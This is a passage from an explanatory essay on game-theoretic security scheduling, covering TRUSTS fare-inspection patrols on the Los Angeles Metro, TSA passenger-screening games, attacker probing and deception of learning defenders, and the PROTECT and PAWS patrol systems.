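> 5. Each x(e) is between 0 and a set limit, which is 1 when there is a single unit.

TRUSTS needs no yes-or-no variables, unlike DOBSS, the airport solver, because the game is zero-sum. The rider wants to pay as little as possible, and the department receives whatever he pays. A rider pays the smaller of the fare and the expected fine. Constraints 1 and 2 keep u(λ) from exceeding either amount, and maximising revenue pushes it up to the smaller one. Each extra type therefore adds only one variable and two simple constraints. The Blue Line has 46,630 types, so a solver that had to consider every combination of their responses separately would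 face 2 to the power of 46,630 combinations.

There are also trillions of possible patrols. Like the air marshals' scheduler, the program avoids listing them by working only with coverage. In this case, it uses the coverage of each link. The researchers then recover patrols by tracing a path through links with positive coverage, subtracting that path's share of the coverage, and repeating until none remains.

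This basic version can produce patrols that officers couldn't carry out. Constraint 4 limits only the average length of a patrol, so the solution may combine short patrols with some that run past the end of a shift. Officers may also have to change trains constantly. Yin and colleagues fixed the first problem by giving each starting time its own copy of the graph, which ends when the shift does. To reduce switching, they recorded the officer's last action at each point and added a penalty for every switch. Without the penalty, four-hour patrols averaged 19 to 27 switches, depending on the line. Accepting 3 per cent less revenue brought the average below ten on all four lines.

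The program also slightly overstates revenue because it adds up inspection chances, which can count an evader twice on one patrol even though he pays only one fine. When the researchers recalculated riders' responses to the actual four-hour patrols, revenue was 96.5 to 99.5 per cent of the program's figure. Brotcorne, Escalona and colleagues later used exact inspection probabilities in *Fare inspection patrols scheduling in transit systems using a Stackelberg game approach* (2021).

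### What the simulations predicted

Yin and colleagues tested the method on timetables and ridership data for four lines, with a single patrol unit on each. The department could collect at most $1.50 per rider.

| Line | Daily riders | Rider types | Revenue per rider, 4-hour patrols | Riders who prefer evasion, 7-hour patrols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 149,992 | 26,033 | $1.22 | 6.8% |
| Blue | 76,906 | 46,630 | $1.31 | 4.2% |
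| Gold | 30,940 | 41,910 | $1.45 | 0.01% |
| Green | 38,443 | 19,559 | $1.48 | 0.01% |

The last column counts only riders whose expected fine was below $1.30. The researchers called riders with an expected fine between $1.30 and $1.70 "indifferent", and this group made up 45 to 50 per cent of the total on the Red Line. A rider with an expected fine of $1.40 would still save money by evading, so the table understates the evasion the model predicts.

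At ten checks a minute, one unit can check 2,400 people in a four-hour patrol, which is 1.6 per cent of the Red Line's riders or nearly 8 per cent of the Gold Line's. The break-even rate is 1.5 per cent, so the Gold Line is easy to cover and the Red Line is borderline.

But the inspectors were much slower than the simulations assumed. In the first trials, in January 2012, one unit patrolled the Red Line for four hours on each of two days. The officers checked 851 fares, or fewer than two a minute, cited 41 evaders and arrested three people for felonies. They made every switch on the schedule, so the patrols were practical. At that speed, though, one unit would collect far less than the simulations predicted. In later simulations with three checks a minute and occasional delays, six units working three hours each were needed to raise $1.37 per rider on the Red Line.

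### Interrupted patrols

Catching an evader could also disrupt the rest of the patrol, because an officer who stopped to write a citation might miss her next train, and TRUSTS gave no instructions for what to do after that. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014) report in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* that interruptions occurred in four of five trials, and that officers often abandoned the whole schedule afterwards. Jiang, Yin and colleagues point out in *Game-theoretic Randomization for Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* that interruptions also invalidate the guarantee on the plan's quality, since the optimisation assumes that officers complete every patrol.

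The researchers redesigned the system around a Markov decision process, a model in which an action can lead to any of several next positions, each with its own probability. The new plan specified what to do at every station and time, including those an officer reaches only because of a delay. Officers carried it on a phone and could ask for new instructions when they fell behind.

In simulations with six units on the Red Line, Delle Fave and colleagues raised the chance of a ten-minute delay at each step from zero to 25 per cent. Revenue fell by 75.4 per cent if officers went back to base after a delay, by 37.0 per cent if they continued at random, and by 3.6 per cent under the new plan. Even a 5 per cent chance of delay raised predicted evasion from 11.2 to 74.3 per cent when officers went back to base.

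The team averaged over the riders, whose numbers they knew, but had no good figures for how often delays would happen or how long they would last. To prepare for the worst case, they generated many random sets of delay probabilities, found a plan for each, and chose the plan whose lowest revenue across all the sets was highest.

### Twenty-one days on the Blue Line

In July and August 2013, the sheriff's department let the researchers compare their game-theoretic schedules with uniformly random ones. A team of two officers patrolled the Blue Line for up to two hours on each of 21 weekdays, using a game-theoretic schedule on 11 days and a random one on the other 10. The officers didn't know which kind they had. If a location looked unpromising, they could move somewhere better and ask for a new schedule from there. They did this on eight of the ten random days and never on the game-theoretic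 days.

| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic | Random, with officers' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Evaders caught | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Citations | 5.03 | 3.07 |

Delle Fave and colleagues found all four differences statistically significant. They treated each half-hour as an independent sample, which is a bit generous, because half-hours on the same day share the same officers and conditions. Still, the results are much stronger evidence than the arrest figures from the airport. Officers caught 63 per cent more evaders with the game-theoretic schedules than with the rival schedules, even though the rival schedules drew on the officers' own judgement.

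The improvement came almost entirely from checking more people. Officers caught 16.0 per cent of the passengers they checked under the game-theoretic schedules and 15.7 per cent under the random ones. The game-theoretic schedules sent officers to busier places, where evaders were about as common as elsewhere. Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge that posting officers at the most crowded stations might have worked as well or better in a short trial. They didn't have time to test this, and they expected riders to learn where the officers were.

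The trial didn't measure deterrence or revenue, although the plan was meant to maximise revenue by persuading people to buy tickets. If the plan had fully succeeded, the officers would have caught nobody. Delle Fave and colleagues also say that riders couldn't have learned the inspection probabilities from a few hours of patrols over 21 days. The riders' response to the plan is therefore still a prediction.

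### Why this prior is easier to defend

The sheriff's department supplied hourly counts of people getting on and off trains. Anyone could check these figures by repeating the count, but the list of attacker types at the airport cannot be checked this way.

The counts don't link each boarding to an exit, so they don't give the prior directly. The Gold Line has more rider types than daily riders. Yin and colleagues considered every distribution of trips that would match the hourly totals and chose a central one, using a formula that keeps each trip's share away from zero. The published formula fixes only the share of riders who board and leave in each hour, so two trips with the same boarding and exit hours get equal shares, even if one connects the two busiest stations and the other the two quietest. Unless the researchers used station counts in some other way, the prior is much better evidence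 of when people travel than of where they go. A passenger survey could correct this.

Mistakes about individual types also cost little. On the Red Line, the average type is a trip taken by fewer than six riders, so even a mistake that let all of them travel free would lose the department less than $9 a day. Unrelated errors across thousands of trips tend to cancel out. At an airport, by contrast, an error about one type could affect the only attack that ever happens.

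Large errors would also show up in the department's revenue. If it expected $1.31 per rider on the Blue Line and collected $1.10, it would know within weeks that something was wrong. It might not know whether the error was in the prior, the inspection speed or the assumptions about riders, but it could compare inspection records from different stations and adjust the plan.

The same research group encountered this difference when it scheduled patrols against terrorists on the Metro. In *Security Games in the Field*, Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues (2014) used separate games for fare evaders, terrorists and other criminals, because they thought the three were too different to fit in one Bayesian game. They could evaluate the fare patrols by counting the people caught. To evaluate the counter-terrorism patrols, they held an eight-hour exercise with 80 officers and asked observers at ten stations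 to fill in questionnaires about security.

### What ridership data leave out

TRUSTS assumes that every rider will evade the fare whenever that is cheaper, which is clearly wrong. The Metro Office of the Inspector General calculated that deputies checked 1.41 per cent of passengers in September 2008, close to the break-even rate in the paper. Inspections weren't spread evenly, so many riders must have faced a much lower risk of inspection. Yet only 4.59 per cent of the passengers checked lacked a valid fare. The others may have been honest, overestimated the risk, or dreaded a citation for reasons besides the money, and a count of boardings doesn't show which.

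If the willing evaders are spread evenly across trips, this ignorance doesn't affect the best patrol plan, because leaving out the riders who always pay reduces every type's weight by the same proportion. But it does change the estimate of how much money is at stake. When Delle Fave and colleagues estimated the cost of abandoning schedules after interruptions, they counted only 6 per cent of riders as potential evaders and got $6,500 a day. Counting all riders, as in the game, would have given about $108,000 a day.

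The evaders may not be spread evenly, however. In the May 2009 operation, the evasion rate was 0.87 per cent at Union Station on the Gold Line and 10.70 per cent at Crenshaw on the Green Line. Riders at Crenshaw might be more willing to evade, in which case ridership is a poor guide to where the evaders are. Or they might be as willing as other riders but meet fewer inspectors.

Inspection records can also be misleading. Over the 2009 fiscal year, the share of passengers checked rose and the measured evasion rate fell, to 1.01 per cent in April. The Inspector General's office plausibly attributes this to deterrence. But the deputies had also shifted towards large stations, and in the May operation the two stations with the fewest passengers checked had the highest evasion rates, so the measured rate could have fallen even if no rider changed behaviour. Sheriff's officials also told the office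 that some riders bought a ticket only when they saw an inspector, while others avoided the check.

Yin and colleagues assume that riders know their inspection probability exactly, and support this with a survey in which more than 82 per cent of riders used the system at least three days a week. That isn't enough experience to estimate such small risks. After 40 trips, about a month of commuting, a rider with a 1.5 per cent chance of inspection per trip has a 55 per cent chance of never having met an inspector. If the department doubled the inspection rate to 3 per cent, the chance of meeting no inspector in 40 trips would still be 30 per cent. Many riders wouldn't notice the change for months unless someone told them.

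## Passenger screening at US airports

Fare inspectors on the Metro could treat every rider as a possible evader, but almost every passenger at an airport checkpoint is harmless. The defender still has to screen all of them to have any chance of stopping an attacker. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for this screening in the United States, and in 2016 it was screening about 800 million passengers a year. In *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2016), Brown, Sinha and colleagues modelled TSA checkpoints as a Bayesian Stackelberg game, which they call a threat screening game.

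The TSA used to screen everyone the same way. It then introduced PreCheck, which offers faster screening to passengers who volunteer for a background check. A later initiative, DARMS (Dynamic Aviation Risk Management Solution), was meant to base screening on both the passenger and the flight. The TSA would give each passenger a risk level based on flight history, frequent-flyer membership, PreCheck status and similar information. It would also use intelligence to give each flight a value reflecting how attractive a target it was.

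### What chance fixes and what the attacker chooses

In the game, passengers with the same risk level and flight form a category. The checkpoint has several kinds of machine, and each kind can process a limited number of people an hour. A "team" is a combination of machines, such as an X-ray machine and a walk-through metal detector, and each team has a known chance of detecting each method of attack. The defender decides how many passengers from each category to send to each team, and picks them at random within the category.

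The attacker sees these odds and chooses an hour, a flight and a method, such as hiding non-metallic explosives on his body. He can't choose his risk level, because the TSA has already assigned it. His risk level is therefore his type, and the prior gives the probability that an attacker would have each level.

This prior depends on how often the TSA would rate a real terrorist as low-risk, not on the share of passengers at each risk level. Passenger counts, which supplied the prior on the Metro, here determine only how busy the machines are. Brown and colleagues take the prior probabilities as given and don't say where the TSA would get them.

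Suppose 100 passengers arrive for one flight, and the TSA rates 20 of them high-risk and 80 low-risk. Everyone walks through a metal detector, which catches a certain kind of bomb 20 per cent of the time. The TSA can also send 40 people through a body scanner, which raises the chance of catching that bomb to 80 per cent. If it picks the 40 at random, it has a 44 per cent chance of catching an attacker with such a bomb. If it scans all 20 high-risk passengers and 20 of the low-risk ones, it catches 80 per cent of high-risk attackers but only 35 per cent of low-risk ones.

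If the attacker is rated high-risk with probability q, the plan that uses risk levels catches him with probability 0.35 + 0.45q. This is better than random selection when q is above 0.2, the share of passengers rated high-risk. Risk levels therefore help only if an attacker is more likely than an ordinary passenger to get a high rating. At q = 0.7, the TSA would catch 66.5 per cent of attackers, compared with 44 per cent under random selection.

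The TSA doesn't need probabilities for the choice of flight, because it can work out which flight an attacker would choose. Suppose the 80 low-risk passengers are split evenly between two flights, and a bomb would cause a loss of 10 on flight A and 8 on flight B. If the TSA divides the 20 low-risk scans equally, the expected loss is 6.5 on A and 5.2 on B, so an attacker classed as low-risk picks A. The TSA can then move scans to A until the two losses are equal. This happens at about 14.8 scans for A and 5.2 for B, where the expected loss is 5.78 whichever flight he picks.

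### The optimisation problem

For a single hour, let N(c) be the number of passengers in category c, and n(c, t) the average number of them the defender sends to team t. Team t detects method m with probability E(t, m), and machine type r can process L(r) people. The defender gets D(c) if she detects an attacker in category c and U(c) if she misses him. As before, p(θ) is the prior probability of type θ. The problem is then:

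> Maximise the sum, over all types θ, of p(θ) × s(θ), subject to:
>
> 1. For every category c open to type θ and every method m, s(θ) ≤ x(c, m) × D(c) + (1 − x(c, m)) × U(c).
> 2. The detection probability x(c, m) is the sum, over all teams t, of E(t, m) × n(c, t) / N(c).
> 3. For each machine type r, the n(c, t) for teams that use r add up to at most L(r).
> 4. For each category c, the n(c, t) add up to N(c), and none is negative.

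Brown and colleagues assume a zero-sum game, in which the attacker picks whatever is worst for the defender. Constraint 1 caps s(θ) at the defender's payoff from the worst attack available to type θ, and the objective averages these worst-case payoffs over the types. The plan is therefore Bayesian over risk levels, but it guards against the worst-case choice of flight and method.

If every attacker could obtain any risk level, constraint 1 would be the same for every type. All the s(θ) would then be equal, and the prior would have no effect on the plan. In the example with one flight, the best plan would be to pick the 40 passengers at random. The prior's usefulness therefore depends on whether attackers can influence their own ratings.

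The linear program is easy to solve, but it works with averages, and the TSA can't always turn these into a schedule for whole passengers. Suppose three machines can each take one passenger, and there are three teams, each using a different pair of machines. Sending an average of half a passenger to each team, or one and a half in total, respects every machine's limit. But any two teams share a machine, so only one team can work at a time, and at most one passenger can be screened.

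Brown and colleagues' Marginal Guided Algorithm divides a shared machine's capacity into fixed quotas for the teams that use it, and picks quotas that fit the average number of passengers the ideal plan sends to each team. In one of their examples, two machines can each take six passengers. The ideal plan sends an average of 3 passengers to the first machine alone, 3.2 to the second alone and 2.8 to both. Splitting the first machine's capacity into quotas of 3 and 3 allows this plan. Splitting the second machine's capacity would rule it out, because quotas must be whole numbers, and 3.2 and 2.8 round up to 4 and 3, one more passenger than the machine can take. When no split fits, the algorithm tries the nearest alternatives and combines them.

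### Tests on invented airports

Brown and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated games with five risk levels, five types of machine, ten teams and three attack methods, and averaged the results of 30 games for each setting. The algorithm ran several orders of magnitude faster than column generation, the standard technique for large security games, which often hit its limit of 1,000 rounds before finding the best plan. Its score also matched the theoretical upper limit in these tests, although the researchers could prove this only for games where suitable quotas exist.

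Screening by both risk level and flight scored highest for every number of flights, compared with screening by risk level alone and treating all passengers alike. As in the ARMOR comparisons, this result was guaranteed, because a defender who can distinguish between flights can always ignore the difference. In one game with five flights, the simpler plans protected one flight well and left another exposed.

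*Get Me to My GATE On Time* (Schlenker, Brown and colleagues, 2016) dropped the zero-sum assumption, so the flight the attacker most wants to target may not be the one the defender most fears losing. The program then needs yes-or-no variables for each attacker type's response, as in DOBSS, and solving it becomes NP-hard even when it uses only averages.

Their method, GATE, first solves the game separately for each risk level and discards any attack that could never be the best response for an attacker at that level. It then combines the levels into larger and larger groups, testing only the combinations of attacks that remain. GATE didn't finish any of the tests in this form. A version that stops searching after 30 combinations in a row bring no improvement does work, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best plan.

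The tests used six risk levels, ten teams, two attack methods and three time windows, with 20 random games for each setting. With 80 flights, an exact solver took almost 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours). Across games with 60 to 120 flights, the shortened versions of GATE were about ten times faster on average. They reduced the defender's payoff by less than 0.0411, and that payoff was around −0.6 with 60 flights. One shortened version solved games with 200 flights in an average of 2,396 seconds (40 minutes).

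With 40 flights and unrelated interests, the exact solver scored −0.889 and the two shortcuts scored −0.917 and −0.931, which is 3 to 5 per cent worse. This relative gap widened as the two sides' interests became more opposed. That is a drawback for airports, where the interests are probably close to opposed, though the earlier algorithm handles the exactly zero-sum case.

Neither paper reports any use at a real checkpoint. Brown and colleagues describe joint work with the TSA on the passenger-screening part of DARMS, and Schlenker and colleagues write only that the agency "appears to be moving forward with this model". They used synthetic data because they had no real data. PreCheck was already operating, but the threat screening game was still a study in 2016 and had produced nothing comparable to ARMOR's schedules and arrest records.

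### Probing for a low-risk member

An attacker who can't change his own risk level may be able to send someone else. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) made this argument against CAPS (Computer Assisted Passenger Screening), a system the Federal Aviation Administration introduced in 1999. CAPS compared passengers with a secret profile and flagged the few on each flight with the highest scores, plus a few more at random. Staff might then search a flagged passenger's bags, question him or send him to a separate line.

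A passenger could tell from these checks that CAPS had flagged him. A terrorist group could therefore send a member on an ordinary flight, carrying nothing illegal, to see whether CAPS flagged him. If it did, the group would send someone else. Once the group found a member who repeatedly got through without a flag, it would give him the bomb. The group would not need to learn what was in the profile, and the police would have no reason to arrest the members it sent to test the system.

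Chakrabarti and Strauss quantify this by assuming that an airport can search 8 per cent of passengers thoroughly. CAPS selects 6 per cent of passengers by profile and 2 per cent at random. They also assume, arbitrarily, that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75 per cent of the time and basic screening 25 per cent.

| System | Chance of a thorough search | Chance of catching the attacker |
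|---|---|---|
| Random selection only | 8% | 29% |
| CAPS, attacker known to be low-risk | 2% | 26% |
| Random selection, basic screening improved to 40% | 8% | 42.8% |

CAPS does better than random selection only if the profile flags the attacker more than 6 per cent of the time, which is the share of all passengers it flags. In simulations with various distributions of scores, Chakrabarti and Strauss found that CAPS did worse than random selection if the group required four unflagged trips before attacking, and that the scores were useless if the group required six. This held even when terrorists' scores averaged 70 out of 100 and other passengers' averaged 20.

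The argument is right that a threat screening game's prior goes wrong by treating the attacker's risk level as a matter of chance, when a group with several members can choose among their risk levels. If each member independently has a 70 per cent chance of being high-risk, the chance that all five members of a group are high-risk is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. In the example with 100 passengers, this is below the 20 per cent at which risk levels stop helping, even though the rating works well on individuals.

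But the numbers are less damaging to profiling than Chakrabarti and Strauss suggest. Under their assumptions, a successful prober is only three percentage points more likely to get through than under random selection. If CAPS flagged half of the attackers who hadn't tested it, it would catch 51 per cent of them, 22 points more than random selection. It would then catch more attackers overall than random selection as long as at least 12 per cent of them hadn't probed. The choice between the two systems therefore depends on another unknown probability, the share of attackers who probe.

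### Can probing prevent an attack?

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, point out that a group might call off an attack after a discouraging test. They imagine a lone terrorist who will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25 per cent. He has a 60 per cent chance of being classified as high-risk. Basic screening would catch him 20 per cent of the time and thorough screening 85 per cent.

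If the attacker doesn't test the system, he expects to succeed with probability 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 41 per cent, so he attacks. If he does test it, there is a 60 per cent chance that he learns he is high-risk. He then gives up, because an attack would have only a 15 per cent chance of success. Otherwise he attacks with an 80 per cent chance of success. Testing therefore makes passengers safer, because it lowers the overall chance of a successful attack from 41 to 32 per cent.

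This assumes that nobody can replace him. With the same numbers, a group of two with independent ratings would find at least one low-risk member 64 per cent of the time and succeed 51 per cent of the time. Martonosi and Barnett question whether the ratings would be independent, since intelligence services may notice connections between members, and whether groups have an endless supply of recruits. They are probably right on both counts, but even a small group can benefit from probing.

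Martonosi and Barnett's paper also shows how uncertain the prior was. One published estimate put the chance that the system would flag a terrorist at 90 to 96 per cent. On 11 September 2001, it flagged six of the 19 hijackers, or 32 per cent. Martonosi and Barnett chose 50 per cent as a plausible first guess and acknowledged that nobody knew the key figures.

One response to probing is to search some passengers from every category thoroughly at random, so that no member of the group can be sure of avoiding a search. The threat screening game allows this, and CAPS already did it for 2 per cent of passengers. Another response is to improve the basic screening that everyone goes through. If basic screening catches a fraction b of attackers, thorough screening catches an extra fraction e, and the system flags a fraction C of attackers, the overall catch rate is roughly b + C × e. Raising b by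 five percentage points therefore adds five points to the catch rate whatever C is, while raising C by the same amount adds only 1.5 points if e is 30 per cent.

Better basic screening may cost much more than a better profile, and Martonosi and Barnett don't compare the costs. But its benefit doesn't depend on the prior or on whether the attacker has probed, which is a big advantage when estimates of C range from 32 to 96 per cent. Chakrabarti and Strauss also recommend better basic screening, and in their table it matters far more than the choice between CAPS and random selection.

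### Attackers who imitate another type

Some defenders try to learn the attacker's payoffs by watching how he responds to different plans. An attacker who knows this can mislead them by responding as a different type would. Learning this way requires repeated contact, so such deception is a bigger concern with smugglers or poachers than with a terrorist who attacks once.

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 at either target, while the attacker gains 3 at A and 1 at B. If the guard is at the attacked target, neither side gains or loses anything. If the attacker responds honestly, the defender learns to guard A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. The attacker then expects to gain 3/4 from either target and attacks A under the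 usual tie-breaking rule, so the defender's expected loss is 1/4.

Suppose the attacker behaves as though A were also worth only 1 to him. The defender learns to guard each target half the time. He attacks A and gains 3/2 on average, twice as much as before, and her expected loss doubles to 1/2. She can't detect the deception from his behaviour, because an attacker who really valued the targets equally would do the same.

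The defender has learned her worst-case plan, which she could have computed without watching the attacker. Gan and colleagues proved that, in their class of security games, one of the attacker's best lies always leads the defender to this plan. If the plan gives every target some protection but not full protection, all his best lies lead to it. One of them is to pretend that his interests are exactly opposed to hers.

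So the lie can take away everything the defender hoped to gain by learning, but it can't make her lose more than the worst-case plan allows. The proof assumes the attacker keeps up the pretence indefinitely. If he dropped it after she had settled on a plan, he might gain more for a while, but she would find out. The result also depends on the structure of security games. According to *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), the result doesn't hold in Stackelberg games generally, although later work found a broader connection between such lies and the worst-case payoff. That work includes *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020), which showed that the attacker can always compute a lie that is at least close to optimal.

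### Planning for imitation

The defender can make lying less attractive by changing how she uses what she learns. In the example with two targets, she could guard B with probability 0.49 instead of 0.5 whenever the attacker seems to value the targets equally. An attacker who really valued them equally would then strictly prefer to attack B, so an impostor must also attack B to keep up the pretence. B is worth only 1 to him, so this lie gains him 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would get by being honest.

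Gan and colleagues extend this idea to a complete policy, in which the defender announces in advance her plan for every attacker type she might think she has identified. They found a fast way to compute the best policy under their own measure of quality, and report that it significantly improved the defender's results in randomly generated games.

In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan et al. add a prior over attacker types. A ranger patrols one of two conservation areas. Black-market prices determine the poacher's payoffs, making him type A or type B with equal probability. If both types respond honestly, the ranger can use the best plan for each and averages 0.25. But type A does better by imitating type B, which reduces the ranger's average to zero. The ordinary Bayesian plan, which uses the same patrol against both types, also gets zero.

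The ranger's best policy keeps both patrol plans but makes a very small change to the one for type B, so that type B attacks the second area instead of the first. This lowers her payoff by 0.005 when she faces type B. If type A imitated type B, he would now have to attack the second area too, and he would rather be honest. Her average payoff is 0.2475, almost as much as if nobody could lie.

This policy depends on the prior. If type A were extremely rare, the ranger would do better to accept an occasional lie than to lose 0.005 every time she met type B. But Gan et al. proved that the best policy that gives no type a reason to lie is never worse on average for the defender than the ordinary Bayesian plan under the same prior. This is because the defender can always use the Bayesian plan whatever type the attacker appears to be, in which case the attacker gains nothing by lying.

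Imitation did much less harm in simulations than in the examples. In randomly generated games, a defender who naively trusted the attacker usually did almost as well as if the attacker had been honest, because some lies happened to help her. The harm grew with the number of attacker types. It was also greater when some types were more opposed to the defender than others, so the overall average may mislead a police force whose possible opponents range from amateurs to terrorists.

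Patience can also help the defender. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* describes a 2022 study of repeated games in which the attacker cares less about later rewards than the defender does. Imitation makes him choose worse targets now and benefits him only once she has adopted the wrong plan. If she changes her plan slowly enough, he does better by responding honestly.

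## Coast Guard and anti-poaching patrols

In the games so far, every attacker picks the option that is best for him. Real people make mistakes, and in April 2011 the US Coast Guard began to schedule patrols in the Port of Boston with software that allows for those mistakes. Researchers then applied the same idea to poachers, who attack often enough that attacker types could be estimated from records instead of listed by experts. But the cleanest data came from people paid to play an online game, and park records omit every snare that rangers didn't find.

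### Attackers who make mistakes

Quantal response is a model in which attackers choose better options more often but not always. If A(i) is the attacker's expected payoff from target i under the defender's plan, he attacks target i with probability:

> q(i) = exp(λ × A(i)) / [sum over all targets j of exp(λ × A(j))]

Here exp(z) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The parameter λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the better option. When λ is zero, he is equally likely to attack any target. As λ grows, he comes closer to always choosing his best response.

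The same formula describes a population of attackers who never make mistakes but whose private values for the targets vary at random in a particular way. If the types differ in that way, one number can replace a long list of them.

A small game from Tambe, Jain and colleagues, in *Game Theory for Security*, shows how this changes the defender's plan.

| Target | Defender's payoff, if covered | Defender's payoff, if uncovered | Attacker's payoff, if covered | Attacker's payoff, if uncovered |
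|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 10 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| t2 | 0 | −10 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the defender has one guard, who covers t1 with probability x and t2 with probability 1−x. The attacker expects 1−2x from t1 and 2x−1 from t2. The defender expects 10x if he attacks t1 and −10x if he attacks t2, so she wants him to attack t1.

A perfectly rational attacker chooses t1 as long as x is below 1/2. The defender therefore raises x to 1/2, where he is indifferent. Under the usual tie-breaking rule he still chooses t1, and she gets 5. If x is even slightly higher, he switches to t2 and she loses about 5.

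An attacker with λ = 1.5 switches targets more gradually. At x = 1/2 he picks each target half the time, and the defender's average payoff is zero. At x = 0.28 he expects 0.44 from t1 and −0.44 from t2, so he attacks t1 with probability exp(0.66) / [exp(0.66) + exp(−0.66)], or 79 per cent. The defender's average payoff is then about 1.62, the most she can get against him.

| Probability of covering t1 | Payoff against a perfectly rational attacker | Payoff against an attacker with λ = 1.5 |
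|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 or −5, depending on how he breaks the tie | 0 |
| 0.49 | 4.90 | 0.15 |
| 0.28 | 2.80 | 1.62 |

The third plan makes t1 clearly better for the attacker, so he mistakenly attacks t2 less often. Under this plan, the defender loses 2.1 if the attacker is perfectly rational.

The value of λ can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the payoffs. If an analyst multiplies every attacker payoff by ten, she has to divide λ by ten to describe the same behaviour, so a value that suits one port may not suit another.

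### Boat patrols in Boston

The Coast Guard schedules patrols with PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism). *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) describes it as probably the first real-world use of a quantal response model in security.

Each patrol starts and ends at the base within a time limit. The researchers first let boats travel between individual targets, but this required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets and seemed to micromanage the crews. They then grouped nearby targets into areas. In each area, the crew carries out a short or long activity, and longer activities are more likely to catch an attacker.

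The number of possible patrols is huge, so PROTECT reduces the list before solving the game. The order of visits doesn't affect the payoffs, and if a boat passes through an area twice, only its most effective activity there counts. PROTECT therefore merges patrols that include the same areas and activities, and drops any patrol that is worse than another covering the same areas. Once it has a plan, it picks among the different orders of each merged patrol with equal probability, to make the boats harder to predict.

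Quantal response makes the game harder to solve. If D(i) is the defender's expected payoff from an attack on target i, her overall payoff is a ratio:

> [sum over i of exp(λ × A(i)) × D(i)] / [sum over i of exp(λ × A(i))]

PROTECT's solver, PASAQ, finds the maximum by binary search. It picks a number r and checks whether any plan achieves a payoff of at least r, then tries a higher r if one does and a lower r if none does. Because the denominator is always positive, this is the same as checking whether the sum of exp(λ × A(i)) × (D(i) − r) can reach zero. Each term depends only on how well the plan protects one target, so PASAQ can approximate it with short straight segments, which turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program like the one used at Los Angeles airport. With enough segments and guesses, the plan comes as close to the best one as the user wants.

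PROTECT has no list of attacker types. A risk analysis company valued each target by economic damage, injuries and deaths, and the researchers assumed for simplicity that the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. The remaining unknown about the attacker was λ, the quantal response parameter.

With Boston's payoffs, An and colleagues found that an attacker with λ = 4 nearly always attacks a single target, while one with λ = 0.5 chooses almost at random. Coast Guard specialists in terrorist behaviour advised the team to consider a broad range of λ, so the team used 0.5 to 4. They computed plans for different values of λ and scored each against attackers whose λ values were spread evenly across that range. The plan for λ = 1.5 had the highest average score.

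This procedure reintroduces a prior over attacker types, in which each value of λ is a type and all the values are equally likely. The prior is not based on data from attacks on ports. The researchers also compared only plans designed for a single value of λ, so another plan might have scored better against the whole range.

An and colleagues compare the schedules that people drew up at the port before PROTECT with the ones it generated, and they report how a team of mock attackers judged the patrols before and after the change. The Coast Guard considered the deployment a success and began testing PROTECT in New York. The two comparisons can show whether the boats became less predictable or spent more time at valuable targets, and a mock attacker may spot a gap that the model doesn't account for. But mock attackers know they are taking part in an evaluation, and their opinions can't show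 how often a real terrorist would choose the second-best target.

### Poachers with different priorities

Wildlife rangers have far more attackers to learn from than the Coast Guard does. *Adaptive Resource Allocation for Wildlife Protection against Illegal Poachers* (Yang, Ford and colleagues, 2014) introduced PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), a system designed for Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. It cites a 2007 study that found one ranger for every 167 square kilometres, while New York City has about 28 police officers per square kilometre. Poachers set wire snares, leave, and come back for the animal. People in neighbouring villages sometimes tell the poachers when rangers set out and where they are going.

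PAWS divides the park into one-kilometre squares. A square is worth more to a poacher the more animals it has and the closer it is to where he starts. If rangers are covering the square, he loses a fine plus an amount that rises with distance.

To predict his choice, Yang and colleagues use subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), which replaces the expected payoff in the quantal response formula with a weighted sum:

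> S(i) = w₁ × x(i) + w₂ × R(i) + w₃ × P(i)

Let x(i) be the probability that rangers cover square i, R(i) the poacher's payoff if they don't, and P(i) his payoff if they do. S(i) is a weighted sum of these three quantities, and the poacher sets his snare in square i with probability exp(S(i)) divided by the sum of exp(S(j)) over all squares. The formula omits λ because larger weights have the same effect. Since the risk has its own weight, rather than being multiplied by the stakes as in an expected payoff, the model can describe a poacher who is more or less afraid of rangers than the stakes justify.

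Earlier work gave every attacker the same three weights. Yang and colleagues let the weights vary between poachers in a model called Bayesian SUQR. A poacher's type is his set of weights, and the prior is a distribution over these sets. The rangers still maximise their average payoff over the types.

An invented example shows why the variation matters. Suppose a waterhole square has R = 8 and P = −3, a distant square has R = 4 and P = −2, and every poacher has w₂ = 0.5 and w₃ = 0.2. Half the poachers are cautious, with w₁ = −20, and half ignore the rangers, with w₁ = 0. In every case, rangers cover the distant square 10 per cent of the time. The table gives the share of snares at the waterhole.

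| Rangers' coverage of the waterhole | Cautious poachers | Bold poachers | Both groups together | One "average" poacher, w₁ = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 86% | 48% | 45% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 86% | 43% | 10% |

Modeling the two groups of poachers as one average poacher works well at first. But if rangers patrol the waterhole more, the model predicts that most of the snares there will disappear. This is wrong because most of the cautious poachers had already left and the bold ones stay.

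### Fitting the weights

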